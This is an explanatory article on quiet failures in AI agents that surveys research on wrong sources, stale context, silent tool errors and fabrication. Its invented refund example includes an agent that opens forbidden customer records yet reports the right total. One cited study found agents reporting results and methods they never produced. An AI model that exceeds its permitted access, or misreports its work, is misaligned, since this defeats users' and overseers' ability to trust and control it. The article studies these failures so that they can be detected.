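# Quiet failures in AI agents before output: wrong sources, stale context and misused tools

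## What is a quiet failure in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a database query, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops and writes a reply. A quiet failure is a fault in how the agent worked that raises no error and is not apparent from the final reply. For example, the agent might query the wrong table or rely on a figure that has since changed. The reply still reads well, and the number in it is plausible and occasionally correct.

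Quiet failures are distinct from loud failures and fabrications. A loud failure produces an obvious sign, such as an error message, a crash or a plainly unfinished task. A fabrication is content that the model states as fact without support from its sources or tool results.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The program around the model, often called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction, standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to another program such as a database, a search engine or a payment system. If the model makes a tool call, the harness carries out the request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until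 the model produces a final reply. A single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

An observation is what a tool call returns. The model chooses each step using only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, made up of instructions, messages and earlier observations. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. When a long run gets near this limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version.

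Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a set of tests for e-commerce agents, write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent picks an action, $a_t$, in light of the user's query, the tools it has and the history so far, $h_t$. The environment, meaning the databases and services on the other side of the tools, returns an observation, $o_t$. Then the history grows:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

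The symbol $\oplus$ means that the action and its observation go onto the end of the history as a pair.

This last step matters most for quiet failures because the equation includes no test of whether $o_t$ is right. The loop appends the observation even if it is wrong, and every later action then depends on it. An agent can run the query again or compare two sources, but only if the model chooses that check as another action.

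The full record of a run is its trajectory. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) represents it as a goal, a series of steps and a final reply. Each step contains a thought (text the model writes before acting), a tool call and an observation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) points out that an ordinary log lists the tools the agent called and the parameters it used, but does not show whether the agent's message to the user matched the data or whether its actions followed the rules. Even with the full trajectory, someone has to work that out by comparing the entries.

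Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with defined criteria for success. Many benchmarks score only the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, also scores agents by the final state of the database. When a simple program cannot decide whether a run was good, researchers often use a judge, a language model that assesses whether another model's reply or trajectory is faulty. Anthropic describes such judges as flexible and easy to scale, but their verdicts can vary from one attempt to the next and need calibration against human graders. Some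 judges read only the request and the reply while others read the whole trajectory, which can also affect their verdicts.

### One question, six runs

In this invented example, a manager asks an agent how much a firm refunded in its northern region last quarter. The correct figure is 41,200. The agent can query the firm's database, but its instructions forbid it from opening individual customer records. Six separate runs follow.

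| What the agent did | Figure in the reply | Difference from the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Queried refund requests instead of refunds paid | 46,900 | +5,700 |
| Relied on a figure it had read before a late correction | 40,100 | −1,100 |
| Read only the first page of results | 38,700 | −2,500 |
| Left out refunds in foreign currency | 40,300 | −900 |
| Opened customer records it was forbidden to read | 41,200 | 0 |
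| Made no query and invented a number | 42,600 | +1,400 |

Each time, the manager receives the same sentence stating last quarter's total refunds in the northern region, with only the figure changed. The manager can't tell from the figure whether the agent failed. The invented figure is closer to the truth than two of the figures that came from real queries.

In the run that used refund requests, the database returned the correct sum of all requests, including those the firm later refused, but the manager had not asked for that total. The table's name appears in the trajectory, but only a reader who knows that the firm records requests and payments separately would question it.

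The figure of 40,100 was correct when the agent read it. Then somebody in accounts posted a correction, which left the agent with a stale observation, one that is still in the context but no longer matches its source. Reading the trajectory doesn't help much, because the correction came after the query and isn't recorded there, so a reviewer would have to check the database.

Suppose the database in the first-page run had returned its first page with a success code and no note that more pages existed. This would be a silent tool error, meaning a tool result that is well formed and plausible but wrong, with no sign of failure. Real services do this. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research databases for more records per page than they allow, and six returned fewer records than requested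 and no error.

The foreign-currency run failed because the agent summed a column that holds only amounts in the home currency. The query would have worked for a region without foreign customers, and nothing in the result showed that 900 was missing.

The run that reached 41,200 using forbidden records is an example of what Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success, in which the agent gets the required result but breaks a rule on how to get it. A benchmark that compares the final figure with the true one would give this run full marks.

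*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is a departure of the delivered service from correct service, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. The paper stresses that many errors never reach the outside of the system. In its terms, the run that used the forbidden records is still a failure, despite the right answer, if the firm's specification includes the rule against using them.

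A harder case to classify would be a quarter in which the firm happened to pay every refund request, so the wrong table gave the right total. Strictly, the agent then has a fault but no failure. The looser term "quiet failure" covers this case too, which seems useful because the same query will give the wrong total as soon as the firm refuses a refund.

### Where fabrication begins

The invented 42,600 differs from the other wrong figures because nothing supports it, whereas 46,900 is the sum of rows the agent retrieved. The invented number would still have been a fabrication if it had happened to be 41,200, the correct figure. Wu (2026) writes in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in one personal-assistant system, that fabrication "is defined by absence of grounding" and that an occasional correct answer does not refute it.

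*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses a broader definition of fabrication, which covers any wrong or unsupported value that an agent asserts as fact. In one of its examples, an agent gave total revenue as 32,000 when the answer was 48,750. A truncated read had returned half the rows, and the agent had added them up correctly. The paper classes this as fabrication, and by the same standard all four runs above that queried the database and got the total wrong would count as fabrications. Under the narrower definition, the 32,000 is a quiet failure because it follows from what the agent had read. The paper's fabrication rates therefore include both quiet failures and fabrications in the narrower sense, and anyone comparing the two has to separate the cases first.

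*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication as asserting a value that the tool's result cannot support, which is closer to the narrow definition. In its example, a bank-balance query returns a success code and the garbled value "#Zx!!". An agent that answers $4,182.30 has fabricated the balance under any definition. The paper also counts an agent that reports "#Zx!!" as the balance, but this is a poor example of a quiet failure because a customer would almost certainly notice that something was wrong. An agent that reads missing data as zero is a mixed case, because it has misread the tool's result and the zero it reports has no support.

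Loud failures are easier to recognize. Suppose the database times out and the agent replies that it could not obtain the refund total. The manager knows the figure is missing and can ask someone else. But the agent may instead see the timeout and make up a number, so a loud fault in the tool can still lead to a fabricated reply. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the two terms only for tool faults. A loud fault gives the agent an error message, and a quiet one gives it a well-formed result with wrong content. That usage leaves out the run with refund requests, where the tool worked correctly but the agent chose the wrong table.

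One run can contain both a quiet failure and a fabrication. The agent that read only the first page might report 38,700, which is a quiet failure, and add that most of the refunds were for late deliveries, which is a fabrication because nothing it read gave any reasons. Something similar happened in the system Wu studied. A logging bug gave a language model the text of error messages in place of news items, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. The system sent it to the user as part of a routine digest.

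An agent can fail quietly without intending to mislead anyone. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical account of deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, which excludes accidental misleading. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception in language models, likewise treats misreadings and miscalculations as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. Some research on tools uses stronger words. Sethi and colleagues, for example, report a "dishonest rate", but their labels are based on comparing the reply with the tool's output and declared capabilities, and don't establish intent. Calling a run a quiet failure doesn't rule out intent either, because an agent that meant to mislead the manager could send exactly the same sentence.

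### Three meanings of "silent"

Researchers also call many of these failures "silent", and they mean at least three different things by it.

The oldest use of "silent" in this literature concerns tool errors. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave models a broken calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message, and called these errors silent. Zhang and colleagues and Dip and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, use it slightly more broadly, for failures where the call appears to succeed, the information is insufficient for the task, and the user or downstream agent gets no adequate notice of the gap. In their example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records".

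"Silent" can instead describe a failure's effect on the result of the task. Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the correct outcome, and loud if it does not. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" in a related way, for code that passes its tests but contains security flaws. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) uses it for runs that reach a passing answer through a defective process, and links this to corrupt success.

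A failure is silent in Wu's sense when an error signal exists somewhere in the system but never reaches a person in a form they can act on.

These meanings can give opposite verdicts on the same run. The first-page run is silent by the tool test because the tool gave no error, but if the reported total counts as the outcome, it is loud by Mohammadi's definition because the total is wrong. The run with the forbidden records is silent by Mohammadi's definition because the outcome is intact, but not by the tool test, because every tool returned correct data. Whether a failure is silent in Wu's sense can't be decided from the run alone. The stale figure would be a silent failure in that sense too if the accounts system had sent notice of the late correction to a mailbox that nobody reads. A detection rate for "silent failures" therefore means little unless one knows which of these the researchers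 counted.

Below, "silent tool error" means a wrong tool result without an error signal. "Corrupt success" means the agent broke rules but still got a correct result. Mohammadi's wider sense, any fault that leaves the outcome intact, matters for the experiments on judges. Wu's sense applies to the records of systems in use, where the main questions are how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Some of the failures in those records raised an error somewhere and were quiet only to the user.

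## What kinds have researchers catalogued, and how common is each?

Several research groups have catalogued the ways agents fail, usually as lists of defined categories. Most of these catalogues come from reading the trajectories of failed runs. They include both loud and quiet failures, so none directly shows how common the quiet ones are.

The clearest counts come from Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who classified 170 failed runs in *AGENTRX*. The most common root causes were misreading a tool's output (52 runs) and not following instructions or a plan (41 runs). Invented information was the root cause in 17 runs. The dataset has no separate categories for wrong sources, stale context or missed edge cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

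### The main taxonomies

Researchers usually compare new taxonomies with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST is based on more than 1,600 trajectories from seven agent frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. System design faults include disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes failing to ask for clarification and drifting from the task. Verification faults include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

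MAST describes how multi-agent systems break down, while AgentRx, a benchmark by Barke and colleagues, assigns each failed run a single root cause. Three annotators read runs from three settings step by step and wrote a short note wherever the agent stopped making progress. They merged similar notes until new runs revealed no new kinds of failure, and ended with nine root causes. They then stopped changing the definitions and applied them to 45 runs from other systems to check that the categories worked beyond the original settings.

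Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, sort failures by where they appear in the trajectory. Their taxonomy, part of a diagnostic program called AgentScope, has ten modes:

- Reasoning: wrong context, insufficient context, overlooked context and not following instructions.
- Control flow: stopping too early, failing to stop and looping.
- Action: choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly and runtime errors.

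AgentScope does not show how often each fault occurs naturally. Bi and colleagues made their own dataset by injecting faults into successful runs, so they chose the frequency of each fault.

The largest of these collections consists of debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. A language model did most of the labelling, and a debate could receive several labels. The taxonomy has six broad categories. Failure to recover from an error affected 94.9% of the debates, and faulty consensus 83.4%. The other four categories are coordination, tool and evidence use, reasoning, and communication. When people described failures in 200 of the debates without seeing the taxonomy,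 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of its detailed labels.

### Root causes in 170 failed runs

Barke and colleagues label each run by its critical failure step, the first mistake from which the agent never recovers. In one run, an agent called WebSurfer could not download a research paper, but the agent directing the work kept the run on course by passing the job to another agent, FileSurfer. FileSurfer downloaded the paper but then tried to read it from a file path that didn't exist, and the run never recovered. Barke and colleagues therefore label the run by the file path mistake, as invention of information.

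Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs so that Barke and colleagues could measure how far they agreed. The measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two annotators agreed on 27 of 30 runs and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.88. The mean over the three pairs of annotators was 0.89, which is high. People using the same guidelines can evidently apply these labels consistently, although they could agree even if the labels were poorly defined.

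The table shows how many runs had each root cause. The counts are converted from the published percentages, and the last column combines all four settings.

| Root cause | τ-bench (39 runs) | Flash (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Mixed (45) | All (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 8 (20.5%) | 14 (33.3%) | 15 (34.1%) | 15 (33.3%) | 52 (30.6%) |
| Did not follow instructions or plan | 8 (20.5%) | 10 (23.8%) | 8 (18.2%) | 15 (33.3%) | 41 (24.1%) |
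| Lacked information needed for the task | 13 (33.3%) | 8 (19.0%) | 0 | 0 | 21 (12.4%) |
| Invented information | 1 (2.6%) | 4 (9.5%) | 4 (9.1%) | 8 (17.8%) | 17 (10.0%) |
| Misunderstood the goal | 6 (15.4%) | 0 | 4 (9.1%) | 3 (6.7%) | 13 (7.6%) |
| Hit a safety policy or access block | 0 | 0 | 9 (20.5%) | 1 (2.2%) | 10 (5.9%) |
| Could not reach a tool or service | 1 (2.6%) | 6 (14.3%) | 1 (2.3%) | 0 | 8 (4.7%) |
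| Had no tool for the request | 2 (5.1%) | 0 | 3 (6.8%) | 1 (2.2%) | 6 (3.5%) |
| Made a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (2.2%) | 1 (0.6%) |

The τ-bench runs are simulated retail conversations. Flash diagnoses incidents in cloud services, and Magentic-One is a team of agents for web and file tasks. The mixed group draws on MAST and Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. The mixed group's published percentages add up to 97.7%, so one of its 45 runs is missing from the table.

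In all four settings, misread output is at least as common as failure to follow instructions, and both are more common than invention. The pooled percentages are less reliable than this ranking because they depend on how many runs the researchers took from each system. For example, lack of information accounts for 12.4% of all runs but only 6.1% without τ-bench.

Counts could also look quite different depending on which step of a failed run is labelled. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace failures back to the earliest fault that led to them. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, that fault came before the step human annotators had marked as decisive. This doesn't mean the annotators were wrong, because they were marking where the run became unrecoverable, not where the fault began.

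Giving each run a single label also leaves out most of the failures. Barke and colleagues marked 402 separate failures in the 125 runs from τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One, but the table counts only one per run. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When ended when a content filter stopped the directing agent, after which the harness issued a final answer that no agent had written. Barke and colleagues sampled 44 Magentic-One runs from the same collection. If they drew them from those 58, at least 12 must have ended this way, yet only nine have an access block as their root cause. The annotators must have traced the other failures to something else.

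### Five kinds of quiet failure

The faults in the refund example fall into five kinds: using the wrong source, relying on stale context, misusing a tool (including misreading its result), missing an edge case and breaking a constraint. The table shows the nearest categories in each taxonomy.

| Kind | MAST | AgentRx | AgentScope | Pitre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | None | None | Wrong context | Evidence retrieval or mapping failure |
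| Stale context | None | None | Wrong context | None |
| Misused tool | Reasoning–action mismatch, in part | Misinterpretation of tool output; invalid invocation | Action mismatch; invocation issue | Tool or evidence result misread, ignored or not shared |
| Missed edge case | None | None | None | Edge-case handling failure |
| Broken constraint | Disobeying the task specification | Instruction or plan adherence failure; intent–plan misalignment | Not following instructions | Output-format or instruction-following error |

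Stale context fits these categories worst. MAST has a mode for losing the conversation history, but that doesn't describe an agent that retains a figure after it has gone out of date. AgentScope's "wrong context" covers irrelevant, invalid or misleading information, which would include both an outdated figure and one from the wrong table. Separating the two would mean going back to the trajectories.

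Under AgentRx's definitions, the agent that reported refunds of 40,100 before the late correction neither invented nor misread the figure, which matched the tool's output. A judge using AgentRx's checklist would probably have to choose its fallback label, "inconclusive". The agent that queried refund requests instead of payments is almost as hard to classify, because one annotator might decide that it misunderstood the goal and another that it misread the table.

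Silent tool errors don't fit clearly into any category either. AgentRx counts an error as a system failure only if there is an explicit sign, such as a timeout. Its category for misread output includes agents that considered only part of a result, but in the refund example the database gave the agent only the first page.

Regrouping AgentRx's root causes gives 53 runs with a misused tool and 41 with a broken constraint (54 if misunderstood goals are included). Another 17 runs involve invented information, and 45 have causes outside the five kinds, such as access blocks. The remaining three kinds have counts of zero only because annotators had no label for them.

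Even 41 is probably too high for broken constraints, because the category also includes skipped and unnecessary steps. In one annotated trajectory, Barke and colleagues repeatedly apply the category to a web agent that "did not get information for specified date". That agent left a job unfinished, which is different from opening customer records against instructions.

Mapping one research taxonomy onto another is also difficult. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents with private information, describes its mapping to MAST as "many-to-one and approximate". When Barke and colleagues ran their program on 1,022 MAST trajectories, 7.6% received labels that MAST lacks. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais are more optimistic in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). They merged over sixty categories from 27 papers into six clusters and take the overlap between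 independent taxonomies as evidence for their grouping. But one of the clusters they match to MAST covers flaws in benchmarks, which MAST doesn't classify.

### Different definitions, different counts

Pitre and colleagues label some of the kinds of failure that AgentRx leaves out. The table shows the share of their 3,211 failed debates with each label. A debate can have more than one label, so adding the rows together would count some debates more than once.

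| Label | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assumption or guess | 764 | 23.8% |
| Evidence retrieval or mapping failure | 715 | 22.3% |
| Weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence | 567 | 17.7% |
| Tool or evidence result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |
| Edge-case handling failure | 249 | 7.8% |
| Output-format or instruction-following error | 114 | 3.6% |
| Tool or evidence result misread | 14 | 0.4% |

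The share for edge cases depends heavily on the task, at 27.9% in one set of programming problems and 3.0% elsewhere. The retrieval figure is only a rough guide to how common wrong sources are, because it also includes debates in which the agents failed to find the evidence they needed.

The biggest disagreement with AgentRx is over misread results, which are the root cause in 30.6% of its runs but appear in only 0.4% of the debates. Part of the reason must be that the models had no tools in many debates. AgentRx's category also includes calculation errors and overlooked parts of a result, which Pitre and colleagues label separately. Wang and colleagues, whose runs come partly from the same collections as AgentRx's, traced only 10 of 95 failures to the phase in which an agent interprets a result. Misreading is therefore a common cause under AgentRx's definitions, but the 30% figure doesn't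 apply to other ways of counting.

Invention is also hard to count, because AgentRx's category includes altering information and leaving out relevant information without justification. Fewer than 17 of the runs may therefore have fabrication in the narrow sense as their root cause. Wang and colleagues count a dropped observation as a failure to integrate what the agent had read, and reserve fabrication for asserting something the agent had not observed.

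However, more than 17 runs may contain a fabrication, because an agent may have invented something after the critical step, or earlier and then recovered. Some of the 21 runs in which the agent lacked information may also involve made-up values. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test in which users left out details that a tool needed, and models tended to make up plausible ones instead of asking. AgentRx therefore supports the claim that invention is less often the root cause of failure than misread output or ignored instructions, but it doesn't measure how many replies contain something invented.

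### Faults in successful runs

AgentRx contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure how often agents make the same mistakes and still succeed. This is a serious gap for studying quiet failures, because selecting runs with failed outcomes excludes cases like the agent that opened forbidden customer records and reported the correct figure of 41,200.

Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer. A language model looked for errors without knowing the outcome and found at least one in 91.2% of the debates. Errors with tools or evidence appeared in 39% of the successful debates and 38% of comparable failed ones, and reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both. The two groups differed much more in how often agents stuck with a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. The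 model worked from different instructions for the two groups, and Pitre and colleagues advise treating only large differences as meaningful.

Sebin and colleagues applied the MAST failure taxonomy to 310 runs, across three models, of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. With Kimi-K2, more than 90% of successful runs contained repeated steps. MAST classes repetition as a failure, although it can be sensible when an engineer is watching whether a service recovers.

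Incorrect verification, where the agent wrongly approves a result, is more worrying. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives its frequency in failed and successful runs with the same three models:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call a faulty check the strongest predictor of failure, but later list it among the faults from which agents can recover. Both descriptions fit the figures. Half of the successful GPT-OSS-120B runs contained a faulty check, and a score based only on the outcome would have missed all of these faults.

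Where researchers look also affects what they find. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) combines 397 failure records from the literature with 1,196 episodes from the software site GitHub. It treats differences between the two sources as differences in how visible failures are, not in how often they happen. People can only report failures they notice, so public reports probably contain too few quiet ones. Wu's taxonomy of silent failures partly avoids this problem by following one system over time, but it covers only that system.

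The models in these samples are also getting old. Barke and colleagues used GPT-4o for the τ-bench runs, and Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some of them very small. Stronger models may have a different mix of faults. In Sebin and colleagues' data, failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, the most successful of the three models, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful.

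Newer models still have these problems. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 scientific research runs by eight combinations of model and harness, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. They identified 45 failure patterns, and the same ones recurred across all eight combinations. Some agents reported results that their code did not produce, or described methods that, according to their logs, they had never run. Many of these failures were not visible in the final report and could be found only by comparing it with the code, data and logs.

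## How does an agent come to use the wrong source?

To answer a question from a database, an agent has to find tables that might hold the answer, choose among them, pick columns and filters, and run a query. It can make a mistake at any step and still get a result, because the database checks only that the query is valid, not that it fits the question.

How often agents choose the wrong table depends heavily on how many they have to choose from. If researchers supply the right tables, or only a few tables in total, most mistakes are in the columns and filters. If the agent has to search a large catalogue, it often misses a table it needs.

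### Nine ways to fail

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tested agents on 815 questions without telling them which databases to use. Each question came with a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases, and about three quarters of the questions needed data from more than one. The agents wrote their queries in SQL, the standard database language.

One question is about the types of vocals in a song that shares its title with a film. The film rents for 0.99 and has fewer than three copies in stock. The agent must find the film's title, *Badlands*, in a film rental database and then look up the song in a music database, but the question doesn't mention either database.

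Luo and colleagues list nine ways to fail at such tasks. The examples in this table are based on the film question and another about university courses.

| Stage | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding databases | The search misses a required database | The music database isn't in the search results |
| Choosing databases | The agent leaves out a required database that was available | It queries only the film database |
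| Choosing databases | The agent adds a database it doesn't need | It also queries a second film database |
| Choosing databases | The agent picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous question | It counts computing courses when the user meant physics |
| Choosing databases | The agent asks what the user meant but doesn't use the answer | It keeps the computing database after the user says "physics" |
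| Planning | The agent has the right databases but the wrong plan for combining them | It treats the film and music queries as independent |
| Planning | The agent doesn't pass a result to the next query, or runs the queries in the wrong order | It searches for songs before it has the film's title |
| Writing the request | The request to one database loses part of the question | It drops the condition on stock |
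| Running the query | The query doesn't return the right result | It returns the singers instead of the types of vocals |

Most of these failures raise no error. The last one is mixed, because it also covers invalid SQL and queries that time out.

Agents lost many tasks at each stage. In one setup, Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for 482.5 of the 815 questions. It also had the right plan for 282 of those, and got the right results for 94 of those 282. (The half comes from ambiguous questions, where each possible meaning is worth half a point.) The other three models finished with 85 to 87. These scores probably understate what the agents can do, because some reference queries use conditions that aren't in the question. For example, one returns only five film titles, although the question sets no limit.

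### Finding and choosing databases

In these tests, the search tool's first 50 results contained an average of 93.8% of the required databases, but the complete set for only 86.5% of questions. For the other 13.5%, the agent could succeed only by searching again. The first ten results contained the complete set for 57.2% of questions.

Complete sets are harder to find when a question needs more databases. If each required database appears in the results with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ appear is

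$$P(\text{all found}) = p^n$$

For questions that needed four or five databases, the top ten results contained 79.8% of the required ones on average. If each database were found independently at that rate, the chance of finding all of them would be 41% for four and 32% for five. In practice, the top ten contained every required database for 40.8% of these questions, but for only 3.9% of questions that needed six or more.

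An agent can produce an answer without finding all the sources it needs. If a firm keeps online and in-store refunds in separate databases, an agent that finds only one will report a total that is too low, and nothing in the result will show that the other database is missing.

Agents also make mistakes when choosing from what they have found. The best combination of model and method, GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes, picked exactly the right databases for 60.6% of questions. Hermes is a program that lets the model search and inspect databases for up to 30 turns. Across seven models, it averaged 53.5%, compared with 21.9% for a simpler method in which the model looked at no more than three databases and then decided once. Hermes had access to much more evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much its design helped.

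Sometimes the question doesn't make clear which source to use. For example, a user asks how many courses "the department" offers, but the physics and computing departments are in different databases. On 105 such questions, agents that didn't ask for clarification chose the right database 18–20% of the time. They couldn't have scored above 50%, because the same choice was scored against both meanings. Letting them ask one clarifying question raised their accuracy to 58–61%. A simulated user answered only if the agent asked about the right ambiguity.

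### Columns and filters

When the agent already has a small set of suitable tables, most of its mistakes come later. In *From Benchmarks to Production*, Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues (2026) tested FLINT, a program the company Kensho uses to turn questions about financial data into SQL. They asked it 359 questions about two datasets, one with 24 tables and one with 18. It got 117 wrong, and all 117 queries ran.

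| What was wrong | Queries | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 71 | 60.7% |
| Filters or aggregation | 30 | 25.6% |
| Tables | 16 | 13.7% |

The figure for columns is probably too high. In 50 of those 71 cases the result partly matched the reference, and many of these had the right values but an extra or missing column that didn't matter. Sehanobish and colleagues estimate that a more lenient standard would raise FLINT's accuracy from 68.8% to about 85% on one dataset and from 65.2% to about 76% on the other. Accepting all 50 partial matches gives the same figures. It would also leave 30 errors in filters or aggregation, 21 in columns and 16 in tables, so filter or aggregation errors might be the most common serious problem.

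Some of the column errors were real mistakes. For instance, a "stock price" could mean the last closing price or a closing price adjusted for later events, which are in separate columns.

Filters are difficult to get right in these databases because categories are stored as numeric codes. For example, total revenue is item 28, and annual figures have period type 1. A query with the wrong code is still valid SQL, but it returns a different financial figure for the same company. FLINT looks up the codes before writing its query, and without this step its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on one dataset and 32 on the other. FLINT can also correct a failed query, but only if the database returns an error, which a wrong code doesn't cause.

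Lageweg, Goes and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from Statistics Netherlands (*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, 2026). Its tables contain measures, such as the number of pupils, and dimensions, such as school size, type of education and year. Each dimension uses codes. In one table, A041906 means schools with fewer than 101 pupils and A041907 means schools with 101 to 201, so an agent that confuses the two will return a real statistic about the wrong schools.

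The next table shows how often two models made each mistake on the English questions when they already had the correct tables. A query can contain several mistakes.

| Mistake | Claude 5 Sonnet | GPT 6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required dimension | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Using an unexpected dimension | 20.6% | 14.2% |
| Missing a required measure | 10.6% | 8.4% |
| Using incorrect tables | 4.3% | 3.6% |
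| Invalid SQL | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Across the four models tested, 60–75% of the queries that missed a required dimension filtered on a wrong code rather than leaving the filter out. The models also tended to fail on the same questions. All four chose wrong dimensions for 45 of the 307 English questions they all answered, so a majority vote couldn't have recovered the right query for any of those 45.

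The researchers had supplied the tables, so the rate of about 4% for incorrect tables is little evidence of how well models find them. These errors occurred when a question needed two tables and the model used only one. Lageweg and colleagues also ran a harder test, giving the models the top five results from a search of more than 1,000 tables. For questions that required combining values from two or more tables, only 27% of the valid queries used the right tables. The search was partly responsible, because it returned all the required tables for only 65% of the English questions.

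*Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) also found few wrong-table errors in tests on government data. They made up 4.3% of the errors by an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, while missed filters made up 32.4%. In a typical missed filter, a table has separate rows for men, women and the total, and the agent adds up all three, counting everyone twice. However, only a little over a third of the datasets had more than one table, so in most cases the agent could not have chosen the wrong one.

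All three studies therefore made it fairly easy to choose the right table. Their rates are each about 4%, but they also measure different things. FLINT's 16 table errors are 4.5% of all its questions, the Dutch figures are shares of valid queries, and the figure from Hasegawa and colleagues is a share of errors. None of the studies supports a general claim that agents rarely use the wrong table.

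### Guessing instead of checking

Agents often could have avoided these mistakes by looking at the data first. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by hand to see how agents succeeded or failed. The runs covered three models and ten tasks, with 30 attempts at each task by each model. The tasks involved files, text, spreadsheets and databases, and some included irrelevant tables without telling the agent. Four patterns recurred:

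- **Acting before checking.** The agent guesses how the data is organized instead of inspecting it.
- **Replacing what is missing.** The agent can't find the person or thing in the request, so it uses something similar.
- **Getting distracted.** Irrelevant data in the context leads the agent to a wrong conclusion.
- **Breaking down under load.** The agent writes malformed tool calls, repeats itself or recovers poorly from errors.

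The first three patterns can all lead an agent to the wrong data without raising an error. Malformed calls and endless repetition are usually easy to notice. The models tested were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all run without extended reasoning, so newer agents may show these patterns less often.

A guessed filter value can be particularly misleading. Suppose a manager asks how many refunds the firm paid in its northern region, and the agent filters for "North". If the table stores the region as "N", no rows match and the count is zero. The agent may then report that there were no refunds, when it should have checked which region names the table uses. Because zero is a valid answer, the database may not return an error and the manager may not notice the mistake.

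Automatic scoring can miss this too. Lageweg and colleagues point out that two different queries can both return nothing. If the correct answer to a test question is an empty result, a query with a misspelled filter will get full marks.

### Why names and schemas aren't enough

An agent can't always tell which source is right by inspecting a database. A schema lists the tables, their columns and each column's data type, but it may not show which columns people have kept up to date or what they use a table for.

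*Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding average sales by brand in a sales table with columns called "brand" and "name". The "brand" column is incomplete, and the reliable brand information is in "name", which contains entries such as "Nike Air Max". An experienced analyst at the firm would know this, but to an agent reading the schema, "brand" would be the obvious choice. Telling the agent that both columns contain brands wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't know which one to use.

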